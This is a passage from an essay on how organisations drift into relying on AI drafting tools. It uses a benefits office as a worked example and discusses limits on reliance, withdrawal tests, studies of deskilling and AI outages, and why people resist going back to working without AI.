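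If 5 per cent of the office's 1,000 monthly drafts are wrong, as before, and each check takes 15 minutes, then leaving one more percentage point of drafts unchecked means ten fewer checks a month. That saves two and a half hours of work and lets through half a wrong decision on average. A rise of 60 points lets through 30 wrong decisions a month. At every step, the office therefore faces the same question of whether saving five hours is worth making one claimant's decision wrong.

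If the answer is yes at 20 per cent, it is also yes at 80 and at 100, and if it is no, staff should check everything. Tenenbaum and Raffman find a similar result troubling in the case of a smoker. If every cigarette gives the same pleasure and carries the same small risk, standard theory seems to allow a person with stable preferences only two policies, always smoking or never smoking. But they think someone who smokes a few cigarettes and then quits can be perfectly rational.

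In the office, the all-or-nothing result is easier to accept because each error falls on a different claimant, and the thirtieth claimant's rent matters as much as the first's. A limit somewhere in the middle makes sense only if later steps do more harm than earlier ones, or bring less benefit. They often will, because staff tend to stop checking simple claims first and complicated ones later. The drafts for complicated claims are probably worse, and an error in one does more damage.

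### A worked case

Suppose, then, that each step saves the office 1 unit of value and that step *n* costs *n*/20. The first step costs 0.05 and the sixtieth costs 3. Step *n* adds 1 − *n*/20 to the total, and after *n* steps the total is:

total = *n* − *n*(*n* + 1)/40

| Step | Unchecked acceptance rate | Cost of this step | Net gain from this step | Total since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
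| 1 | 21% | 0.05 | +0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 30% | 0.50 | +0.50 | 7.25 |
| **20** | **40%** | **1.00** | **0** | **9.50** |
| 21 | 41% | 1.05 | −0.05 | 9.45 |
| 30 | 50% | 1.50 | −0.50 | 6.75 |
| **39** | **59%** | **1.95** | **−0.95** | **0** |
| 60 | 80% | 3.00 | −2.00 | −31.50 |

After step 20, each further step does more harm than good. The combined benefit of all the steps stays above zero until step 39, so until then the manager can truthfully say that the office is better off than before it relied on the drafts. If she makes only that comparison, she will allow nearly twice the best number of steps. A fixed baseline is the right tool for noticing that reliance has changed, but she shouldn't decide whether to go further by asking whether the office is better off than at the start.

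Comparing each month with the last works no better in practice. Step 21 loses only 0.05 units, too little to detect among an office's ordinary ups and downs. Steps 21 to 30 together lose 2.75 units, more than a quarter of the total gain from the first 20 steps. So the manager should judge steps in batches. When the rate reaches 50 per cent, she could have one team go back to 40 per cent for two months and compare its errors and backlog with the other teams'.

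The case also shows that the exact position of the line matters little. Any stopping point from step 15 to step 24 gives a total of at least 9, within half a unit of the best possible result. Limits of 37 and 42 per cent are both somewhat arbitrary, but choosing one over the other has almost no effect on the total. A colleague who objects that 40 per cent is no better than 41 is right, but that doesn't mean the office can do without a limit.

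These numbers are invented, and the manager will not know her real cost curve. If costs rise more slowly, the best stopping point is later. If they jump, for example because staff can no longer handle difficult claims, there may be no flat top, and she would want to stop well before the jump.

### Lines, bands, dates and stakes

A *bright line* is a limit, such as 40 per cent, that everyone can see and that leaves no doubt about whether someone has crossed it. Both bright lines and vague standards are somewhat arbitrary. Asgeirsson describes an example from the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott, in which the law requires prosecutors to bring a case "within a reasonable time". Sooner or later, a court will have to dismiss the charges against one defendant and try another whose case differs by a single day. A fixed number of days would be more predictable, but it would sometimes be wrong for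 a particular case because it can't reflect all the reasons for having a limit.

For an office under pressure to save time, predictability is probably worth the drawbacks. Because the monthly readings vary, the office should apply the limit to an average of several months. Otherwise, staff will argue about whether a reading of 42 was due to chance.

It is harder to stop people moving the line when they reach it. In the 2012 essay "Schelling fences on slippery slopes", the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagines offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1 per cent less reluctant to commit murder. The money could do a lot of good, so the offer seems worth taking. But each pill makes him a little less reluctant to take the next. His best course is to commit beforehand to stopping at a certain point.

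A *Schelling fence* is a commitment of this kind at a point that stands out from its neighbours. It is named after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate on conspicuous options without communicating. Gandhi needs to coordinate with his later selves, who will have different values, whereas the man in Quinn's case keeps the same preferences throughout. Gandhi's case may be closer to an office where people who check less come to care less about checking.

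On this reasoning, "40 per cent" is a weak limit because 41 per cent looks much the same. "A person reads the file before we refuse anyone" is stronger because anyone who wants to weaken it has to propose an exception, and people will notice the change.

A *review band* allows for more judgement. The office could let the rate move freely below 35 per cent, require a review once it passes 35, and require a decision from someone senior before it passes 45. This resembles Elson's zone, although he was not writing about institutions. If the rate rose steadily by one point a month, it would enter the band in month 15, and the office would have about ten months to gather evidence. The office could use a cumulative sum to detect the rise before the rate reached the band.

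Bands fail when the review becomes a formality, and whether it does depends mostly on the default. If the rate can stay where it is unless someone proves harm, a busy reviewer will leave it alone. Requiring it to go back to 35 unless someone shows that the drafts have improved gives those who want to check less a reason to collect the evidence.

A *dated review* takes place on a fixed day, whatever the level of reliance. It needs no theory about where the line is, and it can catch changes that the office doesn't measure. In the worked case, stopping at the second annual review, with the rate at 44 per cent, would give a total of 9 units, close to the best, while waiting for the third would leave only 2.7. Reliance can grow much faster than this, as it did at Anthropic in 2026, and a yearly review would then be of little use.

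*Limits set by the stakes* start from individual claims and leave the overall rate to follow. Checking a draft is worthwhile when:

chance of an error × cost of the error > cost of the check

If 5 per cent of drafts are wrong and a check costs $10 of staff time, the office should check any claim in which an error would do more than $200 of harm. If the error rate falls to 1 per cent, the threshold rises to $1,000. This rule has an advantage over the other devices because the threshold rises when the drafts improve, but not when people merely get used to them.

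The rule has weaknesses too. Someone has to put a figure on the harm of a wrongful refusal, and a manager who wants to save time may choose a low one. The rule also treats errors as separate events, but a single software fault could underpay ten thousand people by $50 each without any claim reaching the threshold. The office would still need to check some small claims at random, and perhaps have staff decide some without the software so that they remain able to check its decisions.

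These devices work better together than alone. The benefits office could sensibly require, without exception, that a person read the file before any refusal, apply the stakes rule to everything else, and review both rules every six months in case they have stopped working. A person deciding how far to rely on a chatbot could manage with less, perhaps a short list of things never to send without reading and a date in the calendar to review it.

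### Would this condemn every technology?

Someone could object that the same reasoning would have counted against writing, clocks, calculators and electric light. People came to rely on these in small steps too, and at any point a critic could have warned that the next step led towards helplessness. The world would be worse off if people had heeded those warnings.

The objection holds against one kind of slippery-slope argument. If the critic says the office should never have begun, because 80 per cent is unacceptable and no single point makes a difference, she is using the heap argument in reverse. Asgeirsson points out that such arguments fail on any workable solution to the paradox. Credible slippery-slope arguments depend on evidence about what is likely to happen if people take the first step, and very little on how small the steps are.

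So a critic of growing reliance needs evidence that later steps do more harm than good, or that people who take the early steps tend not to stop. Much technology is acceptable by the same test. If each step towards using spreadsheets brings 1 unit of benefit and a constant 0.1 units of harm, because the arithmetic is as reliable on the thousandth sheet as on the first, then sixty steps have a net benefit of 54 units and there is no reason to draw a line anywhere.

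A drafting system could turn out to be like the spreadsheet. That depends on the error rate in the claims that staff most recently stopped checking, which the office can estimate by reading fifty or a hundred of those files.

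## Can people still manage without the AI?

Reading those files helps only if the reader can still recognise a wrong decision. A caseworker who has approved drafts for five years may have lost that ability, and one who joined in the fourth year may never have developed it. The direct way to find out is a *withdrawal test*, which measures how people perform when the AI is unavailable, whether by design or by accident.

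### What a withdrawal test can separate

People usually do worse when they lose a useful tool, which doesn't by itself show that the tool harmed them. In the invented first audit, caseworkers were right on 160 of 200 claims, or 80 per cent, before they saw the draft. Suppose they now get 90 per cent right with the drafts. If their accuracy returns to 80 per cent when the drafts are removed, they have lost only the system's help, but if it falls to 65 per cent, they have become worse at the job than they were at the first audit.

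Comparing people's work with and without the AI is not enough to show that they have become less able to manage without it. News reports about outages usually contain no more than that comparison, and often lack it.

A poor unaided score can have three causes, and each takes different evidence to establish:

- *Lost skill.* The person could once do the task and no longer can. Showing this takes an earlier unaided score from the same person.
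- *Skill never acquired.* The person learned the job with AI and never learned to do it alone. Showing this takes a comparison with people who learned without AI.
- *Lost willingness.* The person could do the task but gives up sooner. Showing this takes a separate count of the tasks people didn't attempt.

### Giving up after ten minutes with a chatbot

The best evidence on willingness comes from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which reports three randomised experiments on 1,222 people in the United States.

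In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. Some had a chatbot based on GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems, then lost it without warning for the last three. The chatbot already had the solution to each problem, so typing "answer?" was enough to get it. A control group worked alone throughout. Anyone could skip a problem, and pay did not depend on the answers.

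Once the chatbot was gone, the people who had used it solved 57 per cent of the problems, compared with 73 per cent in the control group. They skipped 20 per cent, compared with 11 per cent.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in this experiment. They dropped participants who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. That removed a quarter of the control group but only 3 per cent of the AI group, where people who couldn't do fractions could get the answers from the chatbot. The AI group therefore kept the kind of weak participants who were dropped from the control group, which probably accounts for some of the gap.

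The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this. Everyone first tried three easy fractions without help, and the researchers used these to decide whom to exclude. This removed about 12 per cent of the AI group and 13 per cent of the control group. The control group also had a sidebar, with worked examples, which disappeared when the chatbot did. The gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71 per cent of the problems and the control group 77 per cent, and the difference in skipping could easily have been due to chance.

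The third experiment gave 201 people reading-comprehension questions instead of fractions. The results were 76 against 89 per cent. Here the researchers also counted answers given within five seconds as skips, since nobody could have read the text in that time.

| After the AI was removed | Solved: AI group / control | Skipped: AI group / control | Solved, of those attempted: AI group / control |
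|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fractions | 57% / 73% | 20% / 11% | 71% / 82% |
| Experiment 2, fractions | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 79% / 83% |
| Experiment 3, reading | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 83% / 90% |

The last column is a rough calculation from the group averages. Giving up seems to explain at most about half of the gap in each experiment, even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped. The rest comes from problems they tried and got wrong.

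At the end of the second experiment, the AI group reported how they had used the chatbot. The 61 per cent who mostly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the test problems and skipped 13 per cent. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. This difference does not by itself show that asking for hints is less harmful than asking for answers.

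But participants chose for themselves how to use the chatbot. The 12 per cent who ignored it solved 89 per cent of the problems, far more than the control group, who had no access to it. Neither group used the chatbot, so the people who ignored it were probably better at fractions or keener from the start. The people who asked for answers may likewise have been less able or less interested. The groups' scores on the three easy questions did not differ significantly, but so few easy questions could miss a real difference.

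In an appendix, the main result also holds among people who had solved all three easy questions, at 78 against 85 per cent, although the head counts given for this check are slightly inconsistent.

Ten minutes with a chatbot can't have erased what people in the AI group had learned about fractions at school. But they had missed a warm-up, because the control group had just practised on 11 or 12 problems unaided, and one of the three test problems was a repeat from that practice. The AI group also had to work without help they had come to expect, on a task with no penalty for giving up. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take. They warn that the effect could build up over months of use, but they did not test people again, even the next day.

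*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such trials, puts the size of the effect at about 0.42 standard deviations, which matches the first and third experiments. The second experiment, which was the largest and corrected the flaw in the first, found a smaller effect, 0.19.

### Skills that people never learn

A recruit at the benefits office has no old skill to lose. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people in a similar position. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

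The AI group scored about four points lower on the 27-point quiz, which Shen and Tamkin describe as a difference of 17 per cent, or two grade points. The AI group also wasn't significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The control group had run into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned. This is a bad result for anyone who expects junior staff to catch an AI's mistakes, because they would need the skill on which the AI group was furthest behind.

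Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and grouped the AI users by six patterns of use. People who asked conceptual questions, or asked for explanations along with code, averaged 65 per cent or more on the quiz. Those who handed the coding or debugging to the AI averaged below 40 per cent. Each group had only two to seven members, and participants chose how to use the AI, so these differences are only a lead for further research.

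Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. Students could use AI in a randomly chosen half of the laboratory sessions. All students then took a test without AI, and another about a week later.

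Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than students without it, who averaged 56.3 per cent. In a second session a week later, when nobody had AI, they were still 3.9 points ahead and also wrote better essays. Most had used the chatbot for explanations. The few who had it do the work for them submitted better essays in the first session but had no advantage in the second. Again, students chose how to use the chatbot, so these groups may have differed in other ways.

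Both experiments used the same generation of chatbot, so the model doesn't explain the disagreement, but the instructions might. Shen and Tamkin told their programmers to finish as fast as possible and paid everyone a flat $150, while Contractor and Reyes told their students to learn the topic and said their pay would depend on performance. The tasks also differed. A student who gets help with an essay can spend longer reading, as these students did, whereas a programmer who gets help with the code skips the coding practice. A recruit with a queue of claims and a monthly target is in much the same position as the programmers.

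Other results are mixed too. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial with 117 participants in which ChatGPT improved essays but made no detectable difference to what people learned. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. If caseworkers are like the lawyers, experienced staff could be learning from the drafts while recruits are not.

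In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. Those who asked may have done so because they were struggling. The study also found that people's scores while using AI overstated how well they would do without it, which is more useful for a manager to know.

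All of these experiments were short, but Strömberg and colleagues (2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils over 30 months. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports their estimate that adopting AI raised homework marks but lowered marks in closed-book exams and, later, in entrance exams. This fits with pupils handing in work they haven't learned from. But the study did not assign AI to pupils at random, so those who adopted it may have differed from the others in ways the analysis did not account for.

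The same paper reports a four-week study by Rani and colleagues (2026) of people who used AI dialogue to judge claims. The AI helped them at the time, but they did not detectably improve on the questions they answered before getting help. Their accuracy on new items straight after using AI declined over the weeks. No group went without AI, so either boredom or dependence could explain the decline.

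In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) linked the records of 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 to the entry lists of supervised contests that forbid AI. The patterns are consistent with people getting through the qualifying rounds when they use AI alongside their own practice, but not when they use it instead of practice. Yao's point applies well beyond contests, since two people with very different skills can produce the same AI-assisted work, and their employer can't tell who is more skilled until they work without AI.

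Asking people whether they can still manage without the AI is no substitute for testing them. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and describes an erosion of skills, but part of its evidence is how confident they felt about solving problems alone. A drop in confidence may mean that people's skills have declined or that they now judge those skills more realistically.

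### Skills that people already had

The best-known evidence that experts get worse after working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One aim is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI assistance at the end of 2021. The main analysis compared examinations done without AI before and after that introduction.

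Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent afterwards (145 of 648), according to The ASCO Post. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, HMP Global Learning Network reports. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told *Fortune* that the result surprised him and that he suspected overreliance on AI (Rogelberg, 2025).

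The study can't rule out other causes, because the arrival of AI was not the only difference between the two periods. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects other doctors' published objections. The patients differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera. The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is odd if the doctors had become less skilled. An earlier randomised trial had also found no benefit from the same class of AI, so it isn't clear what help the doctors would have come to rely on.

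Detection fell at all four centres, which supports the study's finding, though the size of the fall varied greatly according to The Hospitalist. The fall also remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. This is a reason to run a randomised version, in which some doctors never get the AI, but not yet to believe that AI makes doctors worse. Even if the fall is real, lost skill seems an unlikely explanation. A doctor who has done 2,000 examinations doesn't forget how in a few months, but might well look less carefully after getting used to the AI's help.

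Airline pilots have used automation for much longer. In a 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, "The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit", 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument.

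The study had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so it shows which skills were weak rather than how far each had declined. The pattern is still a useful warning for the benefits office. A caseworker could fill in the forms as fluently as ever but no longer notice a payslip missing from the file, and a test of only speed and correct form-filling would not detect this.

The office can't copy aviation's timetable either, because rates of forgetting seem to vary widely between fields. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) fits a mathematical model of forgetting to data from four areas, including flying and exams, and the fastest estimated rate is about 25 times the slowest. That range is uncertain because some of the data are correlations that may not reflect forgetting at all.

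### When the AI disappears unexpectedly

Outages remove the AI from thousands of people at once, including those who would never volunteer for an experiment. When Claude went down on 24 February 2026, users filed more than 4,700 error reports at the peak. NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"* takes its headline from a startup founder's joke, not a measurement. The founder also said he hadn't typed a line of code in two months.

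Another outage the following month lasted from a Monday to the Wednesday. Highload, a Ukrainian technology site, relayed interviews from *Business Insider*. In one, Gauresh Pandit, a senior developer at Meta, said he had switched to tasks that didn't involve code. He thought he still had his coding skills, but said using AI had become easier even for the simplest things. He may be right about his skills, but he didn't test them by working on other tasks.

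Outages are generally weak evidence of whether people can manage without the AI, because most are short enough to wait out, and waiting shows only that the work could be delayed. On 29 September 2026, for example, errors began at 14:00 UTC and most services had recovered by 14:59, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026).

Longer or wider outages are better evidence about organisations than about skill. ChatGPT was once down for 34 hours, and Built In's *What the ChatGPT Outage Reveals About How Workers Use It* describes employees looking for their own workarounds, which is a security risk. According to *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage* (Lyon, 2026), users reported trouble with Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok on the same day, 3 September 2026. An office that plans to switch to another chatbot in an emergency may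 therefore have trouble with that one too.

The most encouraging evidence also comes from outages. Contractor and Reyes mention research on customer-support agents who temporarily lost an AI's suggestions because of software faults. During these outages, the agents still worked more productively than they had before the AI was introduced. They had apparently learned something from the suggestions that they could use on their own.

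The longest withdrawal was in Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns. The ban lasted about four weeks. Two groups of researchers compared programmers in Italy with those in nearby countries, using public records from GitHub, a site where people store and share code.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that output fell by around 50 per cent for two working days and then recovered. However, that figure covers only software releases, which are rare, by users who had named an employer or other organisation. Those users' total activity and two broader measures of their output did not change significantly.

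A year later, the same researchers replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 users. The new paper reports no significant overall effect on output over the first four working days, so the dramatic early result did not hold up. Less experienced users were slightly more likely to be active, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Experienced users resolved fewer reported problems. The results for less experienced users give some reason to think that ChatGPT was slowing beginners down in 2023.

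Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 users through the whole ban and for four weeks after it. They found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4 per cent and that beginners had gained the most from having it. Kreitmeir and Raschky found the reverse for beginners. The longer period may partly explain the disagreement, since programming work takes weeks to show up, but the two studies also used different measures of output and different comparison countries.

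Either way, the loss was modest. It reflects the loss of ChatGPT's help and doesn't show whether Italian programmers had become worse than they were before ChatGPT. They had hardly had time to, because ChatGPT had existed for only four months. Many could get round the ban, and other AI coding tools still worked. A ban of the same length today would remove much better tools from people who have used them for years, so the effect would probably be larger.

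### A test for the benefits office

Suppose the office has 20 caseworkers, who together decide 1,000 claims a month. The manager picks ten at random to work without the drafts for four weeks, while the other ten carry on as usual. She makes sure each group includes both people who did the job before the software arrived and people who joined later. The office assigns claims at random, so neither group gets the easy ones. This avoids the main weakness of the colonoscopy study.

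The experiment must not harm claimants, so a senior reviewer should decide every claim in both groups again from the file, without knowing who had a draft, before any letter goes out. The reviewer's decisions also serve as the right answers for scoring. Emergency payments should be left out of the test.

Four weeks is long enough to see whether people recover their skills. On the first day, staff will be hunting for old forms and passwords. If accuracy starts low and climbs each week, they were out of practice, but if it stays low, there is another cause. A shorter and cheaper version could follow *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), in which knowledge workers kept diaries during four days without language models and gave interviews afterwards. Diaries would show which tasks people put off, but not how well they did their work.

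The manager should announce the test but not the exact date. If staff know the date, they will revise for it, and the test will measure how well they do after revising. A secret test would be closer to a real outage, but staff would have good reason to resent it. She should also promise not to use anyone's score in an appraisal. A separate, unannounced one-day drill can check practical matters, such as whether the office still has the paper guidance.

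People may also cheat. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the group without AI used it anyway, and about 25 per cent did so in the second pilot despite clearer warnings. Shen and Tamkin then changed recruitment platform and recorded participants' screens. The office could block public chatbots on its network, which it should probably do anyway when staff handle claimants' private data. It should also record who asks to be excused, because METR found many developers unwilling to work without AI.

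Suppose the group without drafts handles 300 claims and the other group 500. The margin of error on the difference in their accuracy would be about 5 percentage points. The margin would be about 7 points if the group without drafts were compared with the first audit, which found 80 per cent accuracy on only 200 claims. A score of 75 per cent without drafts could therefore be chance, but a score of 65 per cent is unlikely to be. The true margins are somewhat wider, because one weak caseworker can lower the score on dozens of claims.

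The manager should decide in advance what would count as dependence, based on how an outage would affect claimants. At the rate above, the whole office would decide 600 claims a month without the drafts, so a month-long outage would leave 400 people waiting. If the office can normally clear 50 extra claims a month, catching up would take eight months. She might call the office dependent if the backlog from a month-long outage would take more than three months to clear, or if accuracy falls by more than 10 points without the drafts.

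Several results are possible, and they call for different responses:

| Result without the drafts | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 80% right throughout, but far fewer claims decided | No skill lost; the office depends on the drafts for speed |
| 70% right in the first week, 80% by the fourth | Rusty skills that return with use |
| Long-serving staff 80% right, later recruits 60% | Recruits never learned to decide claims alone |
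| Long-serving staff 65% right throughout | Lost skill, unless claims have become harder |
| 80% right on claims attempted, but many passed to a supervisor | Lost willingness, or lost confidence |

The first result would make the office dependent by the manager's standard even though nobody had become worse at the job. Retraining would waste money. The office would need spare staff or a backup system, though it might reasonably accept a rare backlog in exchange for quicker decisions the rest of the time. The third result is easier to miss, because the average across all staff could look acceptable for years, until the last people who learned the job by hand retire.

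## Why going back stops being considered

A caseworker who does well in a withdrawal test may still refuse to work without AI again. METR (2026) encountered this problem among software developers. In August 2025 it began a new trial of AI coding tools with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in an earlier trial. As before, it forbade AI on a random half of the tasks they submitted. In February 2026 METR reported that the results had become unreliable, partly because a growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI.

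Some people stayed out of the trial altogether. Of the participants surveyed, between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which the researchers had forbidden AI.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which could explain some of the reluctance. A developer would now earn $900 for 18 extra hours on a task, instead of $2,700. METR thinks the cut probably contributed, but that developers held back mainly because they now expected more from AI. That seems right, because low pay is a reason to skip the whole trial, but it explains why people held back particular tasks only if they also expected those tasks to take much longer without AI.

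Those expectations could be wrong, as they were in the earlier trial. In the new trial, the returning developers took 18 per cent less time when AI was allowed, and the new recruits 4 per cent less, though the margin of error for each result includes a slowdown. The true benefit is probably larger, because the trial is missing the tasks and people that developers expected AI to help most.

The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* went further and blamed the trial's failure on developers refusing to take part. But the trial collected data on more than 800 tasks, and METR says the refusals and omissions seem to affect a minority of developers and tasks. They also don't show that anyone had lost the ability to program, since someone who expects a task to take 20 hours without AI still expects to finish it.

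### What people would want in return

Economists measure this kind of reluctance by asking people how much money they would want in return for going without something. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,908 American AI users in March 2026. Each user saw one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random, and said whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for that amount.

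From the answers, the researchers estimated that half of users would accept about $11. The average was much higher, at $124.50, because a minority valued AI far more, and 12 per cent refused even $500. In July 2025, the average was $98 and half would have accepted about $3. But attachment has not grown steadily. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which tracks the same measure, reports that individual valuations fell slightly between March and July 2026, even as the number of users rose.

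The typical American user would apparently accept the price of a cheap lunch to give up chatbots for a month. But in a survey of 349 people who use AI for technical work, published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent would give up 29 per cent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. That is $2,900 for someone earning $10,000 a month.

METR itself calls this evidence weak. It had an AI model estimate each respondent's salary from their employer and location, and some respondents named sums larger than their salary. An employee's answer may also miss much of the tools' value, since the employer gets most of it.

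All of these answers are hypothetical, and it is easy to refuse $500 when the offer isn't real. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (2018), an earlier study of digital services, included some experiments in which participants really had to give up Facebook. METR suggests similarly taking AI away from some of the people surveyed for a month. Until someone does, the developers who avoided the trial are useful evidence, because they were making decisions about real work.

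Even a real payment wouldn't show what people were being compensated for. Suppose a translator earned $4,000 a month before she used AI. After some years of using it, she earns $5,000 with it but would earn only $3,500 without it. She would want $1,500 to give it up for a month. Of that, $1,000 is the income AI added, and the other $500 makes up for lost skill or lost clients. A survey would record only the $1,500 total. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count the whole sum as a benefit to the user. It is a fair measure of what access is worth to her now, but they acknowledge that they leave out any loss or gain of expertise.

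### When people can't go back

An organisation may be unable to return to its old ways because the skills, staff or old equipment have gone. It may be able to return but unwilling, because people's tastes and expectations have changed. Or nobody may think of going back at all. A survey about money can detect unwillingness, but it is a poor way to find out whether people are able to go back or have ever considered it.

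At the pace assumed for the withdrawal test, the benefits office would need 34 caseworkers to decide 1,000 claims a month by hand, and it has 20. It may also have closed its training course and linked the payment system to the drafting software, leaving staff no way to enter a decision typed by hand. Enough money and time would fix each of these problems, so "can't" usually means that the office can't go back soon, or at a price anyone will pay. Butler's treatise similarly supposed that a country could not give up steam overnight.

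David Collingridge described the underlying timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can easily change a technology, but they don't know enough about its effects to see why they should. By the time the effects are clear, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In month 6 the benefits office could have gone back to its old rate of checking with a single email, but nobody had evidence of harm. By month 60 someone might have that evidence, but the people who knew how the office used to work might have left.

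This pattern is common but not inevitable. The office could have checked a random sample of the drafts and learned much earlier how good they were. Collingridge argued for choosing technologies that stay easy to correct.

Economists use a related idea, *path dependence*, for processes whose outcome depends on earlier events and not only on how the options compare now. In 1985 Paul David gave the example of the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned it because most machines had it, and manufacturers kept making it because typists knew it. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that there was little good evidence that any rival layout was better. Their objection applies to AI too, because people may keep using a system either because it is hard to leave or because it is good, and its continued use alone isn't enough to tell which.

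*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how lost skill could create path dependence. Each simulated person does a task either with AI or alone. The value of work done alone equals the person's skill, which rises towards 1 with practice and falls towards 0 with reliance on AI. Work done with AI has the same value, *b*, for everyone. From time to time, each person looks at a randomly chosen colleague and is more likely to copy their way of working if the colleague is doing better.

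If everybody starts as an expert with a skill of 1, AI spreads only when *b* is above 1, meaning that AI does better than an expert. If skills never faded, people would return to working alone as soon as *b* fell below 1. But once everyone has lost their skill, a person who stops using AI starts from nothing and does badly for a while, so few colleagues copy them. With the model's usual settings, the population returns to working alone only if *b* falls below 0.32. Between 0.32 and 1, whether people use AI depends on whether they were already using it.

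A temporary advantage can therefore have a lasting effect. In one set of simulations, where people also occasionally switched at random, Lambiotte temporarily raised *b* from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might. Everyone went back to mostly working alone after an advantage lasting 15 time units, but the population went on relying on AI after one lasting 17. For people who reconsider their use of AI about once a week, 17 units is roughly four months.

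The most practical result is that doubling the speed of relearning raises the point of return from 0.32 to 0.49, which makes going back easier. The speed of forgetting doesn't affect that point. An office that can retrain a caseworker in a month can go back more easily than one that needs a year, even if skills fade equally fast in both.

Lambiotte has not fitted the model to data, and the model leaves out an important factor, long-term planning. The simulated people judge by present results, so none of them will put up with a bad month for the sake of a better year, whereas a manager can do so by paying for retraining.

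In other models, lost skill can also make reliance hard to reverse, but under different conditions. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026), AI-assisted work becomes less valuable as more people produce it, and reliance becomes self-reinforcing only if the loss of skill outweighs this effect. In *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), removing the AI is not enough for recovery once people's abilities have fallen below a threshold. They also need something like retraining or protected practice.

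*The enrichment paradox* makes the most alarming claim, that recovering from a decade of delegation would take centuries. This estimate assumes that people learn in proportion to what they can already do, so a society with almost no skill would relearn almost nothing. The assumption is hard to believe, because complete beginners learn every day from teachers, books and one another, and recovery would be that slow only if the society had lost those as well.

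### When people won't go back

The philosopher Jon Elster discussed *adaptive preferences* in *Sour Grapes* (1983). People with adaptive preferences have come to want what is available and to think less of what isn't, like Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A caseworker who has lost the habit of reading files may say that reading them was always tedious.

She may also be right. Elster distinguished adaptive preferences from those people form by trying the alternatives. One developer in the METR trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Someone who has done both may know that the car is quicker. The preference is more suspect if the person would have defended whichever way of working they had.

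People often prefer to keep what they have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a study of electricity customers in California, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. The researchers offered each group six combinations of reliability and price. Of the customers with the reliable supply, 60 per cent chose to keep it and 6 per cent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with the unreliable supply, 58 per cent chose to keep it and 6 per cent chose the reliable one.

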